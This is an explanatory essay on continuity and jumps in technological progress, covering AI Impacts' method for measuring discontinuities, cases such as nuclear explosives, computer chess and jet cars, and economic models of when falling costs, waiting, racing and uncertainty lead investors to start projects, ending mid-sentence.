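# Continuity and jumps in technological progress: falling costs and the timing of projects

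## What counts as a jump in progress, and what makes a project worth its cost

Technological progress is improvement in what people can make and do, and in what it costs them. Historians, economists and forecasters track it with measures such as the speed of the fastest ship or the price of a book. Many of these measures improve slowly for decades, but a few jump. One explanation for the slow improvement is that many technologies become cheaper each year, and a sensible buyer starts a project at about the time it first becomes worth its price. At that point, the project is only a slightly better deal than what people were doing before. If projects begin this way, a new project should rarely be a much better deal than what it replaces.

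The usual measure of an explosive's power is its relative effectiveness factor, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) has explosives rising from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years. The first atomic bombs, in 1945, reached around 4,500. The United States had spent about $23 billion, in 2018 prices, on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built them.

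Five years earlier, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, had described the same puzzle in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace 2015). Progress was very slow, then America spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP over a few years, and then progress was very fast. Yet she thought the leap owed little to the size of the budget. The puzzle is why the enormous spending and the enormous leap came together, and whether anyone should have expected them to.

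The falling-cost model gives only a partial answer. It allows a new technology to be suddenly very good if it is also very expensive, and rules out only a sudden jump in value for money. The atomic bomb appears to fit, but Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, doubted that it did even as she proposed the model, because nobody had considered building one in earlier years and rejected it as too expensive.

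Grace and her colleagues began studying jumps in technological progress because of their work on forecasting AI. Grace (2015) pointed out in *The Biggest Technological Leaps* that knowing how fast present systems improve and how far they have to go is much more useful to someone who expects AI to advance steadily than to someone who expects a leap. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) adds that a leap would make large shifts of power more likely, and that forecasters disagreed about whether to expect one, so evidence might change some minds. The group therefore studied the history of other technologies. The atomic bomb alone is a poor guide to AI. People who compare the two often have in mind the chain reaction inside a single pile of uranium, but Grace (2015) argued in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this has little to do with the leap in explosive power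 between 1940 and 1945.

### Turning a leap into years

A jump, which the literature usually calls a discontinuity, is a single advance that puts a metric well above its past trend extended forward. A metric is a quantity that someone uses to track progress, and any one invention affects many of them. For the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists metrics including the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton and the number of workers injured.

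How far above? Units are no help, since nobody can compare forty metres of bridge with forty degrees of temperature. AI Impacts converts everything into years of earlier progress. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate. Five years really did pass, so the jump is 95 years. For a trend that runs in a straight line:

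jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ (past gain per year) − (years since the last value)

Because of the subtraction, the formula gives zero if a metric stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once. The method needs at least two earlier data points to calculate the past rate it divides by. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. It calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judged that the new point clearly broke with the trend, since a point that misses an irregular trend is not very surprising.

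Computer chess shows how the calculation works on real data and how much room for judgement it leaves. The Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against each other and published ratings on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength from game results. The top program's rating rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 2935 at the end of 2007, a gain of about 57 points a year. By the end of 2008 the top rating was 3238, a gain of 303 points in one year, equal to 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate.

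AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the jump at a bit over five years, while AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* puts the same jump at four. The figures are consistent because the smaller one subtracts the year that passed. The size of the jump also depends on the starting date used for the earlier trend. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, measured that trend from 1985 and got 50 points a year, which would make the jump about six years before the subtraction and five after it.

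Part of the jump came from faster hardware rather than better chess programs. The association moved to faster test computers in 2008, and Grace notes that the average program on the list gained 120 points when it did. Subtracting those points leaves a jump of only about two years, but this probably subtracts too much, since the trend of 57 points a year already includes earlier hardware upgrades. By any of these estimates, the jump falls short of the ten-year threshold, and it stands out only because the rest of the record is so smooth.

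### Straight lines, curves and starts from zero

A metric on a linear trend gains the same amount each year, while one on an exponential trend grows by the same percentage, so each doubling takes equally long. To measure a jump against an exponential trend, one counts doublings instead of units.

For explosives, the result depends heavily on whether the trend is exponential or linear. By Grace's count, relative effectiveness had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, and then doubled more than eleven times when the nuclear bomb arrived. At 550 years per doubling, eleven doublings would take about 6,000 years. On a linear trend, a rise of 1.5 units in 1,100 years is a little over a thousandth of a unit per year, and at that rate a rise of 4,500 units would take more than three million years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses an exponential trend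 and gives a figure of about 7,000 years. The exact figure hardly matters here, because the bomb was at least thousands of years ahead of either trend.

Other cases are less secure. The SS *Great Eastern*, a giant Victorian steamship, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace measured this as a jump of around 400 years, using the largest British warships as a stand-in for ships in general and extending their growth as an exponential. But the size of those warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Measured against that curve, the jump is only 11 or 13 years. The hyperbola implied infinitely large ships around 1870, so it couldn't have held for long, but it fit the past better than the exponential did, and a forecaster in the 1850s would have had to pick one. AI Impacts normally considers only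 lines and exponentials, and leans toward exponentials in doubtful cases.

Neither kind of trend works for a count that starts at zero. In AI Impacts' example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production. Since there had been no earlier progress, the jump is equivalent to infinitely many years of it. Every count that starts at zero has one such jump, which doesn't show whether scooters suddenly got better, so AI Impacts excludes these cases. This could leave out an important invention that starts out powerful on a scale nobody had used before. AI Impacts replies that such an invention would also show up on some broader, older metric. A first scooter that changed the world, for example, would have noticeably lowered the cost of getting around town. The reply seems right for most inventions, but it depends on someone having measured the broader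 metric.

### A jump is different from a change of pace

After a jump, a metric may go back to improving at its old rate. A change of pace is a lasting change in that rate, and it can happen with or without a jump.

The top chess rating jumped in 2008, which brought a few years of progress forward but did not speed up later progress. The rating barely moved for several years afterwards. At the end of 2012 it stood at 3221, almost exactly what it would have been if the old trend of 57 points a year had continued from 2007.

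Land speed records showed the opposite pattern. Around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, the record's rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour each year, according to AI Impacts. But the new records came in such quick succession that none was as much as ten years ahead of a straight line through all the earlier records. (Fitting several shorter lines to the history does produce a few jumps, of between 12 and 25 years.) Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, had both a large jump and faster progress. One compound discovered in 1987 put the record for the warmest working temperature 140 years ahead of its trend, and the record's rate of improvement then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year.

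Forecasters need to correct differently for a jump than for a change of pace. Missing a jump leaves a forecast off by a fixed amount afterwards, but the error from missing a change of pace grows each year.

### Features, performance and value

The atomic bomb was thousands of years ahead of trend in energy per kilogram, but it may not have been ahead at all in energy per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, and ammonium nitrate with the same explosive energy cost about $5,600. The same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, counting only the cost of making one more bomb, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole project is spread over the nine bombs built by 1946.

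These numbers are rough. The cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot guessed that his cargo had cost $25 million. The prices for conventional explosives leave out the casing and other parts of a finished bomb. So the comparison can't show that atomic bombs were worse value, but it does make it unlikely that they suddenly made explosive energy much cheaper.

AI Impacts sorts metrics into three kinds. A feature is something good to have that is far from the whole purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship or the brightness of a lamp. A performance metric comes close to measuring the main task, such as the cotton that one person can gin in a day. A value metric also takes account of cost, as the price of books does. The distinction matters for the bomb because its energy per kilogram is a feature, while its explosive energy per dollar is a value metric.

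The falling-cost argument applies directly only to value. A buyer waiting for a good deal has no reason to care whether a feature jumps if the price jumps with it. Grace guessed more generally that progress gets smoother as the metric gets closer to what people want, because they search hard for improvements there and usually find many small ones. She also saw that the atomic bomb might be an exception. One aircraft could carry it, while delivering the same energy in ordinary bombs took a whole fleet and its crews, which cost far more than the explosives. The atomic bomb might therefore still be a jump in value once the cost of delivery is included.

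That possibility is a reason to be wary of using value metrics to explain jumps away. With enough metrics to choose from, someone can nearly always find one that stayed smooth. It is safer to ask what the buyers wanted before looking at how the numbers moved.

### What it means for a project to be worth its cost

Costs and benefits usually fall in different years, so they are compared by discounting, which converts a future sum into its equivalent today, called its present value. HM Treasury's guidance for British officials, *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), gave a rate of 3.5% a year after inflation in February 2026, for proposals lasting up to 30 years. Of that, 1.5 percentage points cover impatience and the risk that a catastrophe disrupts the plan. The other 2 reflect the expectation that people will be richer later, so an extra pound will benefit them less.

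Suppose a town can pay £60 million now for a flood barrier that will prevent £100 million of damage ten years from now. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, a pound in ten years is worth 1 ÷ 1.035¹⁰, or about 71p, today. The present value of the benefit is therefore £70.9 million, which is £10.9 million more than the barrier costs. At 6%, the benefit would be worth only £56 million today, and the barrier would not be worth its cost. Future costs are discounted in the same way, so a bill of £60 million due next year has a present value of about £58 million at 3.5%.

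The barrier is worth more than its cost, but it would still be the wrong choice if the town could spend the same £60 million on pumps that prevent damage with a present value of £90 million. Value for money, or cost-effectiveness, means what a project achieves per unit of cost compared with the best alternative use of the money. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* uses the term more broadly, for a judgement that also considers risk, who gains and who loses, and effects that nobody can price. When benefits are hard to price, it tells officials to compare costs with results measured in another unit. Dollars per ton of TNT equivalent is a measure of this kind.

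Grace uses toothpaste to illustrate the point about alternatives. If shops sold it only by the bucket, most people would buy a bucket and be glad to have it. Once shops also sell small tubes, the same bucket at the same price is probably a bad deal.

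## The break-even model and what it predicts

Take a project whose benefits have a present value of V, and suppose its cost falls by the same percentage every year. If it would cost C0 today, then in t years it will cost

C(t) = C0 × e^(−gt)

where e is about 2.718 and g is the rate of decline. In the simplest version of the model, someone starts the project on its break-even date, the first moment at which its cost has fallen to its value. Setting C(t) equal to V and solving for t gives

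break-even date = ln(C0 ÷ V) ÷ g

where ln is the natural logarithm.

As a running example, suppose the project is worth 100 and costs 400 in year 0, and its cost halves every five years, which makes g about 0.139. The project costs 200 in year 5 and 100 in year 10, so it starts in year 10. The surplus at the start, meaning value minus cost on that day, is zero.

Changing the starting cost or letting the value grow changes the break-even date, but the surplus on that date is still zero. If the project had cost 4,000 in year 0, it would break even almost 17 years later. If its value also doubled every five years, it would start in year 5, when value and cost would both be 200. A buyer who reviews the project only once a year might start up to a year late, when the cost could be as low as 87 and the surplus up to 13, but a large surplus would require a long delay or an unexpected event.

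The break-even model predicts no jump in value for money when a project starts. If an older method already does the job for £100, nobody will pay more than £100 for the new one, and when it is first used, the new method achieves about as much per pound as the old one. It may still be far bigger or faster than anything before it if it costs correspondingly more.

The rule that a project starts when it breaks even is crude, since a buyer with no rivals would often do better to wait longer while the cost keeps falling. But it is a useful baseline because it gives a definite prediction to compare with history.

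### Why costs fall before anyone builds

The best-known account of falling costs doesn't explain why the project in the example should fall in cost from 400 to 100 before anyone builds it in year 10. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production, proposed that the cost of making an aeroplane falls as a power of the number already made. Economists call this an experience curve, and one likely reason for it is that workers and managers learn on the job. If experience were the only source of savings, the project would cost 400 for ever, because nobody would be building it and learning how to do so more cheaply.

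However, costs can fall without commercial production. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly while nobody was producing them commercially. The improvements came from research and development, through new materials, changes to manufacturing processes and smaller device features. Because Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, their cases show that this can happen, but not how often.

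Progress in other industries also lowers costs. For example, cheaper steel makes a planned bridge cheaper, even if nobody has built one like it. Measuring how much of a cost decline comes from outside an industry requires separating the effect of experience from the effect of time. This is usually very hard because production tends to grow steadily over time. Lower prices also raise sales, so it's unclear how much production growth lowers costs and how much falling costs increase production.

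Data from the Second World War avoid both problems, because military needs set demand, and production soared and then collapsed, so experience did not grow in step with time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production in the war, including the costs of more than 500 products. At Ford, output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per car kept falling. Across all the data, Lafond and colleagues attributed cost declines about equally to experience with the product and to a general trend over time, which covers everything unrelated to the product's own output, such as knowledge spilling over from other industries. Factories were already making all of these products, so the even split is only a rough guide for products that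 have not yet been built.

In the break-even model, costs fall by a steady percentage. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, report that studies going back to 1965 find roughly exponential improvement in many technologies, with random variation around the trend. They estimated rates for 1,757 technologies, covering 97% of US patents. The slowest, mechanical devices for removing hair and wrinkles, improved by 1.9% a year, and the fastest, a kind of network software, by 228.8%. They inferred these rates from how patents cite one another, because long direct measurements existed for only about 30 technologies. If a cost halves every five years, output per pound rises by 15% a year, which is well within that range.

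The war evidence suggests amending the model to include learning from production. Suppose that outside improvements alone halve the project's cost every ten years, and that experience doubles the rate of decline once production begins. Break-even then comes in year 20 rather than year 10. The project still has no surplus at the start, but its cost then begins halving every five years. *FTT:Power* (2012), a model of the world's electricity sector, contains a stronger version of this effect. Once a technology can compete, extra sales bring learning, which brings more sales, in what the paper calls an avalanche. Starting production can therefore speed up later progress without any jump on the first day. If a technology's cost falls only with its own production, it may never reach break-even unless someone first builds it at a loss.

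### From single projects to a smooth total

An industry usually has many possible projects of different values. For example, a thousand sites could each use one machine, which costs 400 in year 0 and halves in cost every five years, as before. The machine is worth 400 at the best site and 25 at the worst, with 250 sites in each halving of value between them. The owners of the sites worth between 200 and 400 buy in the first five years, the owners of those worth between 100 and 200 buy in the next five, and the last owner buys in year 20. Owners install about 50 machines each year. The total benefit rises smoothly, but by less each year because the later sites are worth less.

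Spending and the number of machines in use grow smoothly only if the machine's value varies from site to site. If it were worth exactly 100 at every site, all thousand owners would buy in year 10. Spending and the number of machines in use would both jump from zero, but value for money would not jump. A single project larger than all the others combined would have a similar effect. A sudden boom in building is therefore compatible with the model, and to see whether value for money jumped, we have to look at what the early buyers paid and what they got.

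### When a faster-improving method overtakes a slower one

Often the choice is between two ways of doing the same job. Suppose that in year 0 the old method delivers 8 units per pound and the new one delivers 1. The old method's value for money doubles every 20 years and the new one's every 5. The new method catches up after T years, when

2^(T/5) = 8 × 2^(T/20)

Since 8 is three doublings, T/5 − T/20 must equal 3, so T is 20.

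| Year | Old method (units per pound) | New method (units per pound) | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 4 | 11.3 |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 25 | 19 | 32 | 32 |
| 30 | 22.6 | 64 | 64 |

Buyers switch in year 20, when the two methods are equally good. The best value for money on offer does not jump at that point, but its rate of improvement rises from 3.5% to 15% a year.

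The switch can easily look like a jump if the data are sparse. In the four years after the switch, the new method makes as much progress as the old one would have made in 16. A researcher with no data between year 20 and year 24 would subtract the four years that passed and report a jump of 12 years, enough to pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. With yearly data from the same curve, the researcher would count the first gain after the switch as a jump of only three years.

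Even without a jump, the change can still harm people committed to the old method. Ten years after the switch, the new method delivers nearly three times as much per pound. Someone who had forecast the industry by extending the old method's record would have been very accurate for two decades, then made rapidly growing errors. They could have seen the change coming in the new method's figures, but only if they had thought it worth tracking a method that was much worse for most of that time.

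Jet-propelled cars followed much the same course. A piston-engined car had held the land speed record since 1947, at 394 miles per hour. The first jet car, built by a physician named Nathan Ostich, reached only 331 in 1962, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Bonneville Jet Wars*. The next year Craig Breedlove reached 407 in a jet car, about 3% above the old record. In July 1964 a car with an engine that drove its wheels reached 403, so the two approaches were nearly level. Jet cars then moved well ahead, and by November 1965 Breedlove had reached 601.

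AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* accordingly finds no jump at the first jet record, but much faster progress afterward. Grace had noticed the pattern in 2015 and found it odd, since jet propulsion seems capable of far higher speeds than a piston engine. She guessed that people start using a new technology when it is only just workable. Racing would encourage this, since a driver needs to beat the existing record by only 1%.

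The cars illustrate the overtaking pattern in speed, not in speed per dollar. Breedlove paid $500 for an engine that the American military had used in fighters, and his rival Art Arfons paid $600 for a more powerful model. The engines were cheap because somebody else had paid to develop them, but the rest of a jet car was expensive. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Craig Breedlove, once the fastest man on Earth, dies at 86* (2023) puts the cost of his 1965 car at $250,000, even with a surplus engine. Jets may have overtaken piston engines on speed per dollar at a quite different date, or not at all.

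### Cheaper inputs and rising spending

The amount people can buy in a year equals what they spend multiplied by what each pound buys. It can grow because inputs get cheaper or spending rises, and the two growth factors multiply.

AI is an example. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) estimates that training compute, the amount of calculation used to create a model, has grown fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the last two figures gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute, although the periods differ. Measured in doublings, about three quarters of the growth comes from spending and a quarter from more performance per dollar. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth in training compute for AI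 models in general since 2010 to spending.

The distinction matters because spending can't rise forever. If a technology's cost halves every five years and its buyers have a constant budget, the amount they buy grows by 15% a year. If their budget then doubles every year for three years, their purchases more than double annually. Once the budget stops rising, purchases go back to growing by 15% a year, but they remain eight times larger than they would have been, a gain that would have taken 15 years at the old pace.

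If the budget instead falls back to its original level, annual purchases fall back too. Anyone who used the extra money to build the world's largest machine would probably hold the record for a long time, because it would take 15 years for falling input prices to make an equally large machine affordable on the old budget.

Something like the start of this sequence happened with AI chips. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold. Performance per dollar was nearly flat at the time, so higher spending must account for almost all of the growth. The chips bought during that surge still exist, but Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

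This arithmetic treats the fall in costs as independent of the budget, which is doubtful if part of the budget pays for research. Would a permanently larger research budget make progress permanently faster? It depends on whether new ideas get harder to find. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work through the case of AI. In their model, improvements in training methods come from experiments that use computing power, and each improvement may make the next one harder to find. The long-run result is

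growth rate of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental computing power

where λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up research and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β above zero, a constant research budget produces smaller and smaller percentage gains, and only a growing budget can sustain a steady pace. If β were zero, a single permanent increase in the budget would raise the pace for good.

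Whitfill and colleagues assume that β is above zero. Given this assumption and the steady growth seen from 2019 to 2025, their model implies that halving the growth of computing power would halve the growth in the length of task that AI can complete. They applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. In the result, AI that succeeds half the time at tasks taking a person a month arrives four years later than it would if the earlier trend continued. The size of that delay depends on the assumption, which many people would reject, that researchers' labour, human or artificial, never limits progress. This excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more computing power.

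The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also predicts that training compute would grow more slowly if investors lost confidence, and that gains would then depend more on better algorithms. Under Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions, algorithmic progress would slow as well, so it would do little to offset a fall in investment.

### Premises, and how their failure would look

The model's prediction that value for money changes smoothly depends on five premises. Any of them can fail, and each failure should produce a different pattern in the historical record.

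People must know the option exists. Suppose nobody thinks of the project in the running example until year 25, when it costs 12.5. It is then worth eight times its cost, and anyone who understands this will want to start at once. A late discovery like this should show up as a large surplus, with heavy spending soon after the idea. There should also be no earlier proposals that people rejected as too expensive.

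The break-even model assumes that the cost falls gradually. If one invention cuts it from 200 to 50 in year 5, a project worth 100 starts immediately with a surplus of 50. In that case, the price of the technology or of some crucial input should show a sudden drop. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) suggests that this is more likely in some technologies than others, because progress in its model is erratic when a few components account for most of the cost. Small jumps have little effect on the break-even model's predictions. AI chips roughly doubled in performance per dollar after mid-2024 as buyers moved to a new generation, but a doubling equals less than two years of progress at the average rate since 2023.

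The technology must also come in all sizes, so that people can start with a small version where it is most useful and build up. If it didn't work at all below some minimum size or quality, there would be no early versions. A period with no projects would be followed by a large and costly first one. That project could still offer unremarkable value for money, because buyers would wait until even the smallest workable version was worth its price.

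The model assumes that investors respond to value. A government that builds the project in year 0 for prestige spends 400 to get something worth 100. The project's accounts should show a loss, and nobody who cares about the return should build a second one until about year 10. If investors are instead slow to build, the first to do so should make unusually large profits and quickly attract imitators.

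Finally, the metric must track value. If it doesn't, it may jump while most customers keep buying the old product, or while the price jumps too, as Grace suspected happened with explosive energy per kilogram. A metric that omits an important cost, such as the crews needed to deliver a bomb, can also stay smooth while value jumps. A sign of this would be customers abandoning the old method much faster than the measured advantage seems to justify.

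These marks overlap, because a large surplus on the first day could come from a late discovery, a sudden fall in cost or a long delay by investors who already knew about the option. To tell these causes apart, a historian needs evidence from before the project began, such as rejected proposals, old cost estimates and the prices of the main inputs. Without it, a defender of the model could explain away any jump by picking whichever of these causes was convenient.

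## Waiting, racing and uncertainty: when investors actually start

Someone who controls a project alone has no reason to start it on the break-even date, because the surplus is zero and the cost is still falling. In the running example, the project is worth 100 and its cost halves every five years, reaching break-even in year 10. An owner who waits until year 11 makes a surplus of 13.

Waiting has a price too, because a surplus that arrives later is worth less today. If r is the discount rate, a start in year t has a present value in year 0 of

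e^(−rt) × (V − C(t))

Near any given date, another year of waiting cuts the cost by about gC, where g is the rate at which the cost falls. It also delays the surplus V − C by a year, which costs the owner about r(V − C). The owner should wait as long as the saving is larger, and start when the two are equal:

gC = r(V − C), which gives V ÷ C = 1 + g ÷ r

With r at 5%, the ratio is 1 + 0.139 ÷ 0.05, or about 3.8. The project reaches that ratio in year 19.6, when it costs 26.5 and starting it yields a surplus of 73.5. Discounted to year 0, that surplus is worth 27.6. Starting in year 15 would be worth 23.6 and starting in year 25 would be worth 25.1, so moving the date by about five years matters little. Starting at break-even would be worth nothing.

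The rule does not depend on the starting cost, so a project that is ten times as expensive begins later but at the same ratio of value to cost. A higher discount rate lowers the ratio, to 2.4 at a rate of 10%. Slower progress also lowers it. If the cost fell by only 2% a year, an owner with a 5% discount rate would start at a ratio of 1.4. A patient owner therefore ends up with a very large surplus only where costs fall much faster than the discount rate.

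### Waiting for faster computers and faster ships

The same trade-off arises when the cost is time rather than money. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, considered a calculation that would take N months on the best computer that a fixed budget can buy today. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A researcher who waits s months before buying the computer will finish after

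s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

Waiting another month helps if it shortens the calculation by more than a month, which it does until the running time has fallen to 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26 months. For a job that would take 41.2 months today, the best plan is to wait a year, then buy a computer and run the job for 26 months, which saves 3.25 months overall. A ten-year job should start after 40 months and will finish about five and a half years from now. Any job that would take less than 26 months should start at once.

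The paper is partly a joke, but the arithmetic is sound if the researcher can buy only one computer and the doubling continues. *Simulations* (2012) contains the same calculation and a warning that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Companies planning large AI training runs face a version of this choice between starting now and waiting.

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, asked when to leave for Barnard's Star, about six light years away. The spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams reports that he started from a ship travelling at 150 kilometres per second, which would take 12,000 years. If the speed of ships doubles every century, later ships will overtake travellers who leave soon. Kennedy called this the incentive trap, because this prospect could put people off leaving at all. But there is a best departure date, after which leaving later also means arriving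 later. According to a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), that date comes after about 635 years, and the journey then takes 145 years.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, compared a steam locomotive of 1804 with the Voyager 1 space probe and found that top speeds had doubled about every 15 years. At that rate, Kennedy's travellers should leave after about 137 years, five centuries sooner than Kennedy calculated. Once the journey takes less than about 22 years, they should never wait. Heller warned that small changes in the growth rate change the predictions dramatically.

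A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that if everyone waited for faster computers, the sales that pay for improvements would collapse and computers would stop getting faster. The waiting rule suits a buyer who is too small to affect progress, but an owner whose project would produce much of the learning has less to gain from waiting.

Kennedy replied on the same site that the calculation matters most in a race to colonise a planet, since a group that leaves too early or too late will arrive last. Rivals in that race therefore have every reason to choose the best date. They don't have the same incentive when one of them can win simply by starting sooner and paying more.

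### Racing for an exclusive claim

Barzel's *Optimal timing of innovations* (1968) analyses what happens when the first to act wins an exclusive right, such as a patent. Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986) restates the model with farmers instead of inventors. A farmer can earn 200 a year in the East. An unclaimed plot in the West would earn the farmer 200 in year t, and its yield rises by 10 every year as the local population grows. The farmer does best to stay in the East until year t and then move.

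If the plot goes to whoever occupies it first, a farmer who waits until year t will lose it. Moving a year early means accepting a loss of 10 in exchange for all the later surplus. Someone else would accept a further loss of 20 to move a year before that, and so on. With a discount rate of 10%, a farmer occupies the plot ten years early. Valued in year t, the ten years of losses total 1,100, the same as all the surplus that follows, so the race uses up the whole benefit of the new land.

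The running example works the same way. If one firm plans to start in year 19.6, a rival can start a month earlier and take nearly the same surplus. The first firm can then plan to start a month before that. Both have a reason to keep moving their start dates earlier until year 10, when no surplus is left. Haddock calls such a start premature because it comes before the best date. The winner still expects to cover the cost, so the project is not premature in the sense of starting before break-even.

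The public may lose less from a race than the racers do, because everybody can use the invention once the patent expires. Duffy (2004) argued in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents* that patent races limit monopoly profits and leave more of the benefit with consumers. In *Patent Auctions*, Abramowicz describes this reasoning as a kind of auction, in which inventors bid by starting earlier and so put the invention in the public domain sooner. In the running example, the value of 100 is only what the winner can collect. If the public gains much more, an early start may be worth the extra cost.

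Society could also avoid the race by assigning the right before anyone begins. Kitch (1977), in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, compared patents to mineral claims on public land, which let a prospector develop a site without others rushing in. The holder of an early, broad claim could follow the sole owner's rule, but competition for the claim could restart the race at an earlier stage.

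Some races also end before anyone has to hurry. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found conditions under which a tiny head start is enough to make rivals give up. The outcome depends on whether a firm that has fallen behind can leap ahead of the leader.

### Pre-emption when the loser can still buy

In most industries, a firm that adopts a machine first can't stop its rivals from adopting it later. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, surveys models in which two firms can each buy a machine whose cost is falling. Each firm takes some business from the other by adopting, and the first to adopt gains more than the second. In Jennifer Reinganum's 1981 version, the firms commit to adoption dates at the outset, and the one with the earlier date earns more.

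Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, assume instead that firms can't commit to an adoption date in advance and can respond to each other immediately. If adopting first is more profitable, each firm will try to adopt just before the other. This moves the first adoption earlier until adopting first is worth no more than adopting second.

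Suppose each firm earns 10 a year while neither has the machine. If only one firm has it, that firm earns 15 and its rival earns 9. Once both have it, each earns 12.5. The machine's price follows the cost in the running example, and the discount rate is 5%. A firm that was sure of going first would buy in year 19.6. When either firm can pre-empt the other, one buys in year 15.3, when the machine costs 48, and the other follows in year 22.2. Each gains 7.7, in year-0 money, compared with neither ever buying, while a firm sure of going first would have gained 11.1.

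So unlike Barzel's race, pre-emption need not drive the gain to zero. It removes the advantage of going first, but the second firm still gets a cheap machine. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from pre-emption is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt together at a late date. The equal division of gains does not carry over in general to markets with more than two firms.

### Waiting to find out more

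So far we have assumed that owners know how value and cost will change. Uncertainty gives them another reason to wait. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and is worth 110 today, but next year it will be worth either 165 or 55, with equal chances. Building now yields 10. An owner who waits will build only if the value rises, which gives a half chance of gaining 65. Discounted for a year at 5%, that is worth about 31 today. Waiting is therefore worth about three times as much as building now, even though the factory's expected value has not changed and its cost has not fallen.

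Economists call this the value of a real option, because the owner has the right, but no obligation, to invest. McDonald and Siegel derived the best time to invest in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (a 1982 working paper, published as a journal article in 1986), and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the approach in a 1994 book. The argument requires the investment to be irreversible, because if the owner could always get the money back, there would be no harm in building now.

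McDonald and Siegel let the project's value drift up and down at random, by a typical percentage σ each year. If it has no upward or downward trend and the cost is fixed, the owner should start when

V ÷ C = b ÷ (b − 1), where b is the positive solution of ½σ²b(b − 1) = r

If σ is 20%, roughly the volatility of the stock market, and r is 5%, then b(b − 1) must equal 2.5, which makes b about 2.16 and the threshold 1.86. An investor should wait to start a project costing 100 until it is worth 186. If the project's value tends to fall by 5% a year, waiting loses more money and the threshold drops to 1.32.

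Their more general formula also allows the cost to fall. Without uncertainty, it becomes the sole owner's rule, 1 + g ÷ r. In the running example, volatility of 20% raises the threshold from 3.8 to 4.3. For a technology that improves this fast, the falling cost is a much stronger reason to wait than the uncertainty.

Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled a developer deciding when to stop research on a general-purpose AI and launch it, with breakthroughs and setbacks arriving at random. More frequent arrivals of these shocks could bring the launch forward or delay it, depending on whether breakthroughs outweighed setbacks.

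One kind of shock clearly shortens the wait. McDonald and Siegel showed that a constant risk of losing the opportunity has the same effect as adding that risk to the discount rate. This connects the patient owner with Barzel's race. In the running example, suppose a rival may take the opportunity at some random moment before the owner starts:

| When a rival is likely to take the opportunity | Owner starts in year | Cost at the start | Value ÷ cost |
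|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 19.6 | 26.5 | 3.8 |
| In ten years, on average | 14.7 | 52 | 1.9 |
| In two years, on average | 11.6 | 80 | 1.25 |
| At once, unless the owner acts | 10 | 100 | 1 |

Even a distant threat removes much of the surplus at the start.

### What waiting and racing mean for jumps

A sensible planner with no rivals would wait well past break-even, and the project would then be a much better deal than whatever it replaced. The break-even model doesn't describe this kind of planning, though it is often taken to. Of the cases above, only in an all-out race for an exclusive claim do investors start at the break-even date.

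To see how large the resulting jump could be, take a firm that hires an old method each year and could replace it for good with a machine. The old method's value for money doubles every 20 years, and the machine's cost halves every five. Because the old method is getting cheaper, the spending that the machine would save shrinks at a rate h of about 3.5% a year. The firm should buy when

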